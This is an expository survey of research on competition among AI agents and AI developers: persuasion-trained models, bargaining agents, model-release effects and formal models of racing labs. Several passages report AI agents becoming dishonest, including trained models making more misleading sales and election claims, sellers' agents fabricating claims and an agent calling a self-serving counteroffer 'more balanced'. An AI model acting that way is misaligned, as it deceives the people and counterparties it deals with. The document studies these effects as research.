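When agents compete for an audience, dishonesty can be a form of defection. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote competing versions of each message, and 20 simulated people said which they preferred and why. In one version of the training, the model learned both to write messages like the preferred ones and to predict the audience's comments.

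The table compares each trained model with its untrained original. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference. Another language model checked the messages about products for misleading claims and the messages in the other two tasks for disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
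| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric also became more common in the campaign statements, as did encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. The sales gains carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons.

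These results do not show that the models won *because* they misled people. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The paper's opening summary sometimes pairs a gain from one model with a harm from another. Most messages still contained no detected falsehoods. However, misleading claims increased in five of the six cases even though the instructions told the models to be truthful, which suggests that the training incentives caused the increase. If both competitors trained the same model in the same way, neither would gain an advantage, but their audience would usually get more false claims.

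Other experiments also suggest that incentives can outweigh instructions. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested six ways of telling competing sellers' agents to be honest. Only a warning that described a penalty to the seller's reputation substantially reduced fabrication, and only with the more capable models. Under pressure to win sales, GPT-4.1-mini fabricated claims 48% of the time despite this warning. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), training a buyer's or seller's agent to get better deals made it less honest. When researchers trained both sides together, the agents closed fewer deals.

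Competition can also protect customers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues that a user who consults several AI providers, each with its own agenda, can do as well as with a perfectly loyal model, provided that some weighted mix of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own. A user with two biased advisers, for instance, may benefit if their biases run in opposite directions. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, find a similar benefit for a varied population if providers can tailor their models to each user. If every user must get the same model, the providers may offer no useful information. These results are theoretical and depend on a mix of providers that a real market might not have.

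### Knowing too much about the other side

More information can make bargaining agents worse at reaching deals. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. Each auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid at least matched the asking price.

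Suppose an item costs a seller $40 and is worth $60 to a buyer, so a trade would create a gain of $20. If neither knows the other's figure, the seller might cautiously ask for $45 and the buyer might offer $55, and they trade at $50. If each knows the other's figure, the seller might ask for $55 and the buyer might offer $45. Both are trying to get $15 of the $20 gain, so they don't trade and neither gains anything.

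The researchers compared agents that knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked with agents that knew everyone's exact values and costs. Full disclosure cut the gains from trade from 95% to 64% of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7. Claude Sonnet 5's gains barely changed. With full disclosure, sellers asked for higher markups over their costs in all ten models tested. Nine of the ten models completed fewer trades when even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain.

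The agents were instructed to maximise their own gains, and the auction gave them no chance to revise a failed offer, so the incentive to demand more was especially damaging without communication. When one buyer and one seller could exchange up to six messages, full disclosure improved results for seven of the ten models, on a score that rewards both reaching a deal and sharing its gains evenly. Agents were not always candid in their messages, however. In another game, a GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" though it raised the agent's own share from 27% to 93%. The other agent objected, and they reached a more even deal.

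Exact information also helped when good deals were hard to find. When agents traded ten kinds of goods, it raised gains for nine of the ten models and made little difference for GPT-6 Sol. With two kinds of goods, it reduced GPT-6 Sol's gains from 98% to 91% of the maximum. A mediator with full information came close to the maximum even in markets where direct bargaining went better with less disclosure. The effect of openness thus depends partly on what it reveals. Seeing a rival's past actions helps deter defection in repeated games, but an agent that knows its rival's limits can tell how much it can demand.

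### An agent that nobody uses

Making a new agent available can change a bargain even if nobody uses the agent. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) call this the Poisoned Apple effect in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*. In their example, Alice and Bob each choose a language model to bargain for them. A regulator sets the rules, such as the number of rounds and whether agents can send messages, to make the outcome as fair as possible.

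With four models to choose from, Alice expects a payoff of 0.49 and Bob 0.50, and the outcome gets a perfect fairness score of 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model, which Bob can use too. Under the existing rules, Alice would use the new model and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules that score 0.990. Under the new rules, neither of them uses the fifth model, but Alice's payoff rises to 0.52 and Bob's falls to 0.46. Alice gains because she would have used the fifth model if the rules had stayed the same.

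Shapira and colleagues estimated how often this might happen using records of 80,100 simulated games between 13 language models. They worked out what would happen when each model joined every possible set of the others. Many releases helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the regulator changed the rules and nobody used the new model.

Letting the regulator ban one model as well as change the rules did not solve the problem. In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, the Poisoned Apple effect accounted for 41% of the cases with a winner and a loser, up from 25%, though the number of Poisoned Apple cases may not have risen. Banning the new model would restore perfect fairness in Alice and Bob's example, but in other cases the regulator scores better by banning a different model and changing the rules.

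This effect comes from the incentive to use the new model under the old rules, and from a regulator that predicts this and responds. It can occur even when agents are obedient and communicate successfully. The regulator in these calculations knows how every pair of models would perform under every set of rules, which no real regulator does. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The calculations treat each release as given, and they show that a developer could gain from releasing a model that nobody uses, but not that any developer has done so deliberately.

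## Racing and restraint when a disaster would ruin every firm

When agents overuse a shared service, their owners lose money but stay in business. A race between AI developers could destroy the whole industry if an unsafe system caused a disaster. The leading firm would lose everything too, so even a selfish firm has some reason to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh use a model of two firms that care only about profit to study how much this incentive restrains them.

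### A model of the race

Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of all its progress so far. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. A firm at the threshold is pacing if it advances at speed *g*, which keeps it there.

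The risk of disaster depends on the more capable firm, and is zero while that firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, disaster can strike at any moment, with a hazard rate that is constant or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety work. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because a model above the threshold stays dangerous until safety work catches up with it.

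Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate *a* with its own progress and shrinks at rate *b* with its rival's. Since *a* is larger than *b*, both firms gain when they advance together. They discount future profit at rate *r*, and a higher *r* means less patience.

In one of the paper's examples, *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at 2 − 1 = 1. If both pace, they advance half as fast and profit grows at 0.5. A stream of profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate *k* is worth 1/(*r* − *k*) today, so pacing from the threshold is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40.

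A constant hazard of disaster works like extra discounting, because later profit counts only if the firm survives to earn it. At a hazard of 0.9, which leaves a 41% chance of surviving one unit of time, racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345, so both firms would prefer to pace together.

The effective hazard summarises a hazard that rises during the race. It is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the rising hazard. In this example, a hazard that starts at zero and rises by about 3.2 per unit of time spent racing has an effective hazard of 0.9.

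### The two cutoffs

The first cutoff compares racing together with pacing together. Racing raises each firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), which is 0.5 in the example, but exposes both firms to the hazard. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the extra growth outweighs the danger. The firms then can't sustain pacing permanently, because either one can start racing and earn at least what it would if both raced, and more if its rival is slower.

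The second cutoff concerns a firm on the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows to speed *g*, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)*a*, which is 1 in the example. The rate *b* does not affect this loss because the rival advances at full speed whatever the leader does. Slowing lets the leader avoid the hazard until its rival catches up. Slowing down while the rival races is therefore worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above 1.

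| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Above 1 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

In these equilibria, each firm's plan depends only on the two capabilities and the threshold, and it must be the firm's best plan from every possible position, including positions the firms never reach.

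Between the cutoffs, the firms face something like a stag hunt, where pacing corresponds to hunting stag. This range has width (1 − *g*)*b*, so it is wider when each firm's progress takes more profit from the other.

In the pacing equilibrium, two firms that are level at the threshold both pace, and a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. If A speeds up, B immediately falls behind and starts racing too. A then gets the racing payoff of 0.345 instead of 0.40. B doesn't need to remember who defected, because catching up is in its interest anyway.

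A very different model also has a higher threshold for restraint when the rival races than when the rival holds back. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose once between pausing and racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and the more capable side is very likely to win. By the paper's formulas, a state should pause if its rival pauses and the harm from a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. If its rival races, it should pause only if the harm would be more than about 8.9 times that value.

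### Slowing down alone

Suppose A is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 over B, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If A paces while B races, B catches up after 0.2 units of time. The value of this slowdown to A depends on what B does next.

| A's plan | B's plan | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Race at once | Always race | 0.345 |
| Pace until B catches up, then race | Always race | 0.340 |
| Pace until B catches up, then keep pacing | Race until level, then pace | 0.370 |

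If A slows down while B always races, A gives up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up slightly worse off. Slowing down is worthwhile if it leads to lasting restraint by both firms. At an effective hazard of 1.2, A would slow down even if B never did, because slowing down would be worth 0.322, compared with 0.313 for racing at once.

A firm's restraint reduces the danger directly only if the firm is ahead. If A and B are level and B races, B's models create the same hazard whether or not A slows down. A can still benefit by dropping back if B would slow down once ahead. Above the second cutoff, B would slow down, so racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium.

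Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion from a winner-takes-all race. Suppose the first firm to deploy a powerful AI system pays 10 and has an even chance of winning a prize of 100. If it doesn't win, a disaster costs each firm 200. Deploying first is worth 50 − 100 − 10 = −60 on average, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −100. If the disaster costs 2,000 instead, the figures are −960 and −1,000. Deploying first is still better by 40, because the expected cost of disaster is the same whichever firm deploys first.

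The comparison leaves out the possibility that both firms wait, which would be worth more than either −960 or −1,000. Tan argues that once a race is under way, a firm has to take its rival's acceleration as given. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh's model also implies that a firm level with its rival should race. The size of the disaster can therefore deter firms only if one firm's restraint can change what the other does.

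Firms can also start pacing too late. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the two firms have raced past the threshold side by side. If they have done so for more than about 0.12 units of time, both would rather race forever than pause until safety work catches up, because during the pause they would lose growth and still face the danger from their existing models. In the pacing equilibrium they therefore keep racing, even though both would have preferred to pace from the start.

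### Progress that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, developers have internal models that outsiders can't observe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a deployment lag *L* before a rival can observe a new model. Models earn profit and create danger only once they are deployed.

Suppose A starts racing in secret. B keeps pacing for *L* units of time, then sees A's first accelerated model and starts racing too. By then, A leads by (1 − *g*)*L*, and B cannot close the gap while A keeps racing.

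With a constant hazard of 0.9, the value of this defection has two parts. (Both count from the moment A deploys its first accelerated model, since nothing A does can affect profits before then.)

- For the first *L* units of time, A's deployed models advance at speed 1 and B's at 0.5. A's profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. After allowing for discounting and the hazard, its expected value falls at a rate of 3 − 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4.
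- After that, B's deployed models advance at full speed too. A's profit grows at 1, and its expected value falls at a rate of 2.9.

Adding the two parts gives

value of defecting = (1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9

With no lag, this payoff is 0.345, the same as from ordinary racing. As the lag gets longer, it approaches 0.417, which is more than the 0.40 from pacing. It equals the pacing payoff when e^(−2.4*L*) = 0.232, so the longest lag that still permits pacing is about 0.61 units of time. With that lag, A's hidden lead reaches 0.30, and while both firms race, the lead raises A's profit about 36% above what A would earn if they were level.

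The same calculation gives the longest lag for other constant hazards.

| Hazard | Longest lag that permits pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any |

In the last row, secret racing would be unprofitable even if B never responded. But just above the first cutoff, firms need to observe each other almost immediately.

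The example is not calibrated to the real industry. If firms discounted profit at 10% a year, one unit of time would be 30 years, and the longest lag at a hazard of 0.9 would be about 18 years. A firm racing against a rival that stood still would then raise its profit by only about 7% a year, which is very slow for a frontier developer.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their internal research, because this would shorten the lag. Their assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful, since an AI agent could cause harm inside a company before the company releases it. If hidden models can cause harm, secret racing would be less attractive than these figures imply, because the danger would begin before the extra profit.

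A short lag allows pacing but doesn't guarantee it. With any lag, two firms that are level can still race because each expects the other to, even above the second cutoff. This is a Nash equilibrium because a firm that slows down while its rival races loses profit without making anyone safer. It is a weaker kind of equilibrium than the one in the table of cutoffs, because it doesn't require the firms' plans to make sense from every position.

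### Patience and faster safety work

Patience helps firms cooperate in ordinary repeated games. In this setting, however, patience has no effect on whether pacing is an equilibrium if the rival responds at once and the hazard is constant. A firm that starts racing gets the faster growth and the danger at the same time, so it has no early gain to weigh against a later loss.

Patience does matter if the hazard rises during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous stages. The table keeps the rising hazard from the example and changes only the discount rate. The cutoffs stay at 0.5 and 1.

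| Discount rate | Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | Pacing, but not universal racing |
| 3 | 0.90 | Racing and pacing |
| 5 | 0.62 | Racing and pacing |
| 8 | 0.41 | Racing only |

With a deployment lag, patience helps sustain pacing even if the hazard is constant, because the lag gives a defector an early gain. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is possible with lags of up to 0.61 when the discount rate is 3, and up to 0.98 when the rate is 2.

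Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs, because firms that pace can then grow almost as fast as firms that race. At a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is possible once *g* reaches 0.1, and universal racing stops being an equilibrium once *g* passes 0.55. But faster safety work also makes racing less dangerous, because firms take longer to get far ahead of the threshold. If the hazard rises gently with that distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety work advances almost as fast as the firms can.

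### Strategies that depend on the past

Firms could also base their plans on everything that has happened, as in a grim trigger that punishes racing with permanent racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that such strategies can sustain permanent pacing only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing, which is the condition that sets the first cutoff. Remembering past behaviour therefore does not help firms pace permanently at hazards below that cutoff. The result holds for a broad range of profit functions, but the proof that the grim trigger works also requires that the hazard never exceed the second cutoff, because above it a firm might not want to carry out the threat to race.

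Below the first cutoff, firms that respond to past behavior could still sustain an outcome other than permanent pacing or racing. The paper rules this out only when firms are impatient enough. In the example, the discount rate plus the effective hazard would have to exceed 5, so a discount rate of 3 is too low.

History can also support turn-taking: one firm races while the other waits, and then they swap. This is possible if the discount rate plus a constant hazard is less than *a*, and the hazard is between the cutoffs. Each firm's profit grows so quickly during its own turn that both can earn more than they would by pacing. The threat of a permanent race keeps them to the arrangement. The public would be worse off than under pacing, because the firm whose turn it is goes past the safety threshold.

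At higher hazards, a firm can benefit from its rival's wish to survive. If the firm pauses, it leaves its rival in front, with a reason to let safety work catch up. Fudenberg and Koh use this to calculate a minimum payoff for each firm, and from that a maximum probability of disaster by any given date. The argument requires a discount rate above *a* and safety work that advances at more than half of racing speed.

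### Shared ruin and safety work

The model has only two firms and no separate prize for winning, whereas *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds a contest for a prize to the effects of discounting and shared danger. The two-firm model's results also depend on how completely a disaster would ruin the firms. If each disaster permanently halved both firms' profits instead of ending them, a hazard of 0.9 would affect their expected profits as a hazard of 0.45 does in the original model. That is below the first cutoff, so they would race. A disaster could kill many people and still leave developers with enough future profit to make racing worthwhile.

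The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so an equilibrium with racing may be far from what the public would choose. If the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would be willing to pace at lower hazards.

Another assumption is that safety work advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead lets firms divide their resources between speed and safety. A firm that races then has fewer resources left for safety, so racing is more dangerous than with a fixed *g*. This could make firms more willing to hold back. But if one firm's safety research protects both, each has a reason to leave the work to the other. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model also implies that if one firm could credibly commit to slower, safer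 development, its competitors should slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, a rival that has fallen behind responds to a slowdown by racing to catch up, and only then slows down, if at all.

### A rival that may never stop

Firms in the pacing model can slow down and speed up again at will. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study the opposite case, in which a firm that stops developing can never restart. The danger comes only from further development, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If both are known to be rational and see each other stop at once, neither goes further than the point where it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. (This limit may be infinite if the hazard stays low enough.)

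The result changes when a firm suspects that its rival would never stop, and learns only after a delay whether the rival has stopped. In the paper's numerical example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The outcome then depends on how long a firm takes, on average, to notice that its rival has stopped.

| Average delay | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| 3 units of time | Willing firms both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
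| 1 unit | Both race until disaster |
| 0.5 units | Willing firms have at least some chance of stopping |

Reducing the delay in learning that a rival has stopped from 3 units to 1 makes restraint harder. At 3 units, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped runs a large risk, so it may as well stop at the agreed time. At 1 unit, waiting is less risky, and neither firm wants to stop first. At 0.5 units, a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow quickly, which makes stopping worth the risk. Even then, the guarantee is weak, since two willing firms might still race forever with a probability of up to about 90%.

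In the pacing model, a shorter deployment lag never hurts. The difference probably comes from whether firms can reverse their decisions. A firm that paces can start racing as soon as it sees its rival racing, so it risks little by pacing. A firm that has to dismantle its research teams to prove it has stopped takes a much larger risk.

### When firms do not know the danger

In the pacing model, both firms know the hazard and the position of the safety threshold. If they are instead uncertain about the hazard, racing becomes more attractive, even if the average hazard stays the same. Suppose the constant hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.7, which averages 0.9. Racing is worth 0.476 in the first case and 0.270 in the second, for an average of 0.373, compared with 0.345 when the hazard is known to be 0.9. Most of the value of racing under uncertainty comes from the low-hazard case. Pacing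 is still better, at 0.40, but by a smaller margin.

Experiments on climate change suggest that uncertainty about the threshold for disaster is a serious obstacle to cooperation. Groups of players had to invest enough of their own money in cutting emissions to avoid a collective loss. According to a review in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups coordinated well when they knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't. Groups facing an uncertain threshold still did better than groups facing none. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports mixed evidence on whether knowing the odds of each possible threshold helps. These experiments are only a rough guide to AI companies, because the groups were small, played for modest sums and had no rivals to overtake. But AI developers have no agreed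 measure of how much capability is safe, so their situation is closer to that of the groups that didn't know the threshold.

### When firms disagree about the danger

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that even those who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe. Roussel and colleagues leave such disagreements to future work, but the pacing model gives some idea of their effect.

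Suppose A puts the hazard at 0.9 and B puts it at 0.4. Both value pacing at 0.40, but A values racing at 0.345 and B values it at 0.417. B will race, however worried A is. Permanent pacing is possible only if the less worried firm also puts the hazard above the first cutoff.

If B's estimate were 0.6 instead, B would also prefer pacing, at least when it could observe A immediately. But B would be tempted to race in secret whenever the deployment lag was longer than 0.09, compared with 0.61 if it shared A's estimate. A moderate disagreement can therefore prevent pacing when progress is hidden, even if it would not when progress is visible.

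Firms may also disagree about where the safety threshold is. Suppose both put the hazard above the threshold at 0.9, but B places the threshold 0.1 higher than A does. When B advances to the level it considers safe, A sees this as a defection and races to catch up. Once A has caught up, it believes both firms are 0.1 above the threshold. A would rather keep racing than wait for safety work if it believes they are more than about 0.06 above the threshold. The result could be a permanent race, even though both firms wanted to pace.

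The disagreement is even more dangerous if each firm thinks it is the more careful one. In the earlier winner-takes-all example, suppose each firm believes its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance. Deploying first is then better than letting the rival do so by 60 if a disaster means a loss of 200, and by 240 if it means a loss of 2,000. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the firms most afraid of a catastrophe may rush the most.

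## The prize, the number of rivals and the fear of falling behind

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model has no extra reward for finishing first, but other models add one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in a journal in 2016, set out one of the first formal models of an AI race.

### Cutting corners to win

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

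A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ. Taking the win from an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also loses 0.01 in the cases where it would have won anyway, which with *n* teams happens 1/*n* of the time. The gain and the loss balance at

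*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

With a maximum capability of 2, enmity of 1 and five teams, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of 1, so there is no danger. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose by taking a risk.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams that know more, again with a maximum capability of 2.

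| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks with safety the weaker it is. When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on the gap between the top two teams. Suppose the leader is 0.2 more capable than the runner-up and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could draw level by dropping to 0.3. That would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1, which is better than a 50% chance that the leader succeeds, worth 0.5 to the runner-up. So the leader has to cut its safety to 0.4. The runner-up would then have to drop to 0.2 to draw level, and would gain nothing by it.

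Both patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can make the race safer. With a maximum capability of 6 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

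### Why visibility helps in some races and hurts in others

In the pacing model, by contrast, a shorter deployment lag never makes cooperation harder. The main difference is that teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level only once. They can use information about a rival to choose that level, but they can't respond to what the rival does next. Firms in the pacing model can, which helps deter each from speeding up.

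The firms also learn different things in the two models. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a firm a reason to hurry, while learning that a rival is still holding back gives it a reason to do the same. An outside evaluator at a real AI company could discover both. This suggests that an evaluator might do more good by confirming that a company has kept to agreed limits than by publishing how capable its internal models are, although neither model tests that directly.

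### Two reasons to race

Nobody can measure capability on Armstrong and colleagues' scale, so their percentages mean little outside the model. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models a race in calendar time. Three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps to that share throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

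Slower progress gives safety research more time. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. Slower progress also means more months spent with dangerous models, but in the baseline the benefit of the extra research is larger than the harm from those months.

Two forces make the labs go faster than they would if they acted together. When a lab speeds up, it puts its own future profit and that of its two rivals at risk, but it considers only the risk to itself. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The labs also compete for a prize, commercial leadership, which accounts for half of the industry's value at the end. A lab that arrives one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

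Waiting one more month lowers a lab's expected payoff by 0.25% through discounting and another 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize, or 2.75% in all. The delay makes its own models less dangerous, but they account for only a third of the industry's danger. So the lab will wait only if a month's delay by *all* the labs would cut the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) by about 0.083, three times 2.75%. If the labs acted together, their odds wouldn't change and the whole reduction would count, so a cut of only 0.0025 would be enough.

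Gan compares the race with a common rule, which sets one research share for every lab to maximise their combined expected payoff.

| Version of the model | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing for the prize, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
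| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In the model, the labs finish in under six years even if they devote only 0.06% of their computing power to research. Computing power doubles every six months, so by the end that 0.06% is more than the labs' entire computing power at the start.

The share of the danger that comes from the prize depends on which of two forces is removed first, the prize's reward for speed or each lab's failure to count all the danger it adds. Removing the reward for speed first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. If each lab already counts all the danger it adds, the chance is 33%, and removing the reward for speed closes only the last 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply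 each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

### One lab's restraint

If one lab alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Smaller cuts by one lab achieve about the same fraction of the reduction from a common rule at the same share. If one lab drops to 10%, its rivals drop to 46% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three dropped to 10%.

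Rivals do not always slow down when one lab does. When all the labs are nearly level, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down too if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value, but speed up if the prize is small.

A promise by all three labs to keep to the common rule would also fail, because each lab would gain by breaking it. This is partly because Gan assumes that each lab fixes its research share once, so no lab can respond to a broken promise. A lab that could respond within weeks might deter its rivals from breaking the promise, as in the pacing model.

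Labs can also offset safety measures that don't limit speed. If each lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%, the most they could. The chance of catastrophe would then fall only to 53.6%. With the same safety spending, a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%. The White House Accord of September 2026 covers safety controls but not speed, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race.

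### Publishing everything at once

Immediate publication of all capability research would remove both forces in the model. All three labs would reach each milestone together, so research could not win any of them the prize. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward. If the labs were equal, each would account for a third of the total time saved and a third of the total danger added. Comparing a third of the gain with a third of the danger gives the same answer as comparing the totals, so each lab would choose as if it were deciding for the industry, and all three would settle at the slow pace of the common rule.

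Real releases of AI models and research fall well short of this. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start, and a lab that keeps some research private can still use it to get ahead. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the published findings. It also leaves out people who might use published methods to cause harm, because Gan treats the danger as AI that pursues unintended goals or escapes control. A lab that published alone would give its rivals its findings without getting theirs.

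### How much the numbers depend on judgement

The inputs are assumptions about a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would use half their computing power for capability research, then worked out how much a head start must matter for them to choose this. The calculation therefore can't show that a prize drives real labs. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half, and a head start mattered as much as before, racing labs would use only 8.4% of their computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

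A lower estimate of the danger also changes the explanation. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The prize accounts for 69% of that gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed last. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality matters slightly more. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% to 10%, though the survey questions weren't about this scenario. When the chance at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality would push labs past the assumed 50% even without a prize.

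The finding that racing is more dangerous than the common rule is more reliable than the estimate of how much more dangerous it is. Racing remained much more dangerous in the cases Gan tried, but the labs' payoffs exclude the money they earn from customers during the takeoff period, and the common rule reflects only the labs' interests, not the public's.

### More rivals

In Gan's model, two racing labs would use 11% of their computing power for capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three would use 50% and face a 75% chance. Four would use 95%, which is everything left after safety research, and face an 81% chance. Labs do more capability research when another joins because each has one more rival to take the prize from and its own models make up a smaller part of the danger. These figures assume that an extra lab adds danger only by changing how fast the labs go. If each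 lab instead brings its own danger, labs may do less capability research as more join, but total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and with greater risk.

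In their model, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, quoted by the policy school where she works (UChicago Harris, 2026), is that a catastrophe would also hit firms outside the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The same reasoning applies in Tan's winner-takes-all race. Tan also cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), in which a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in reducing that risk.

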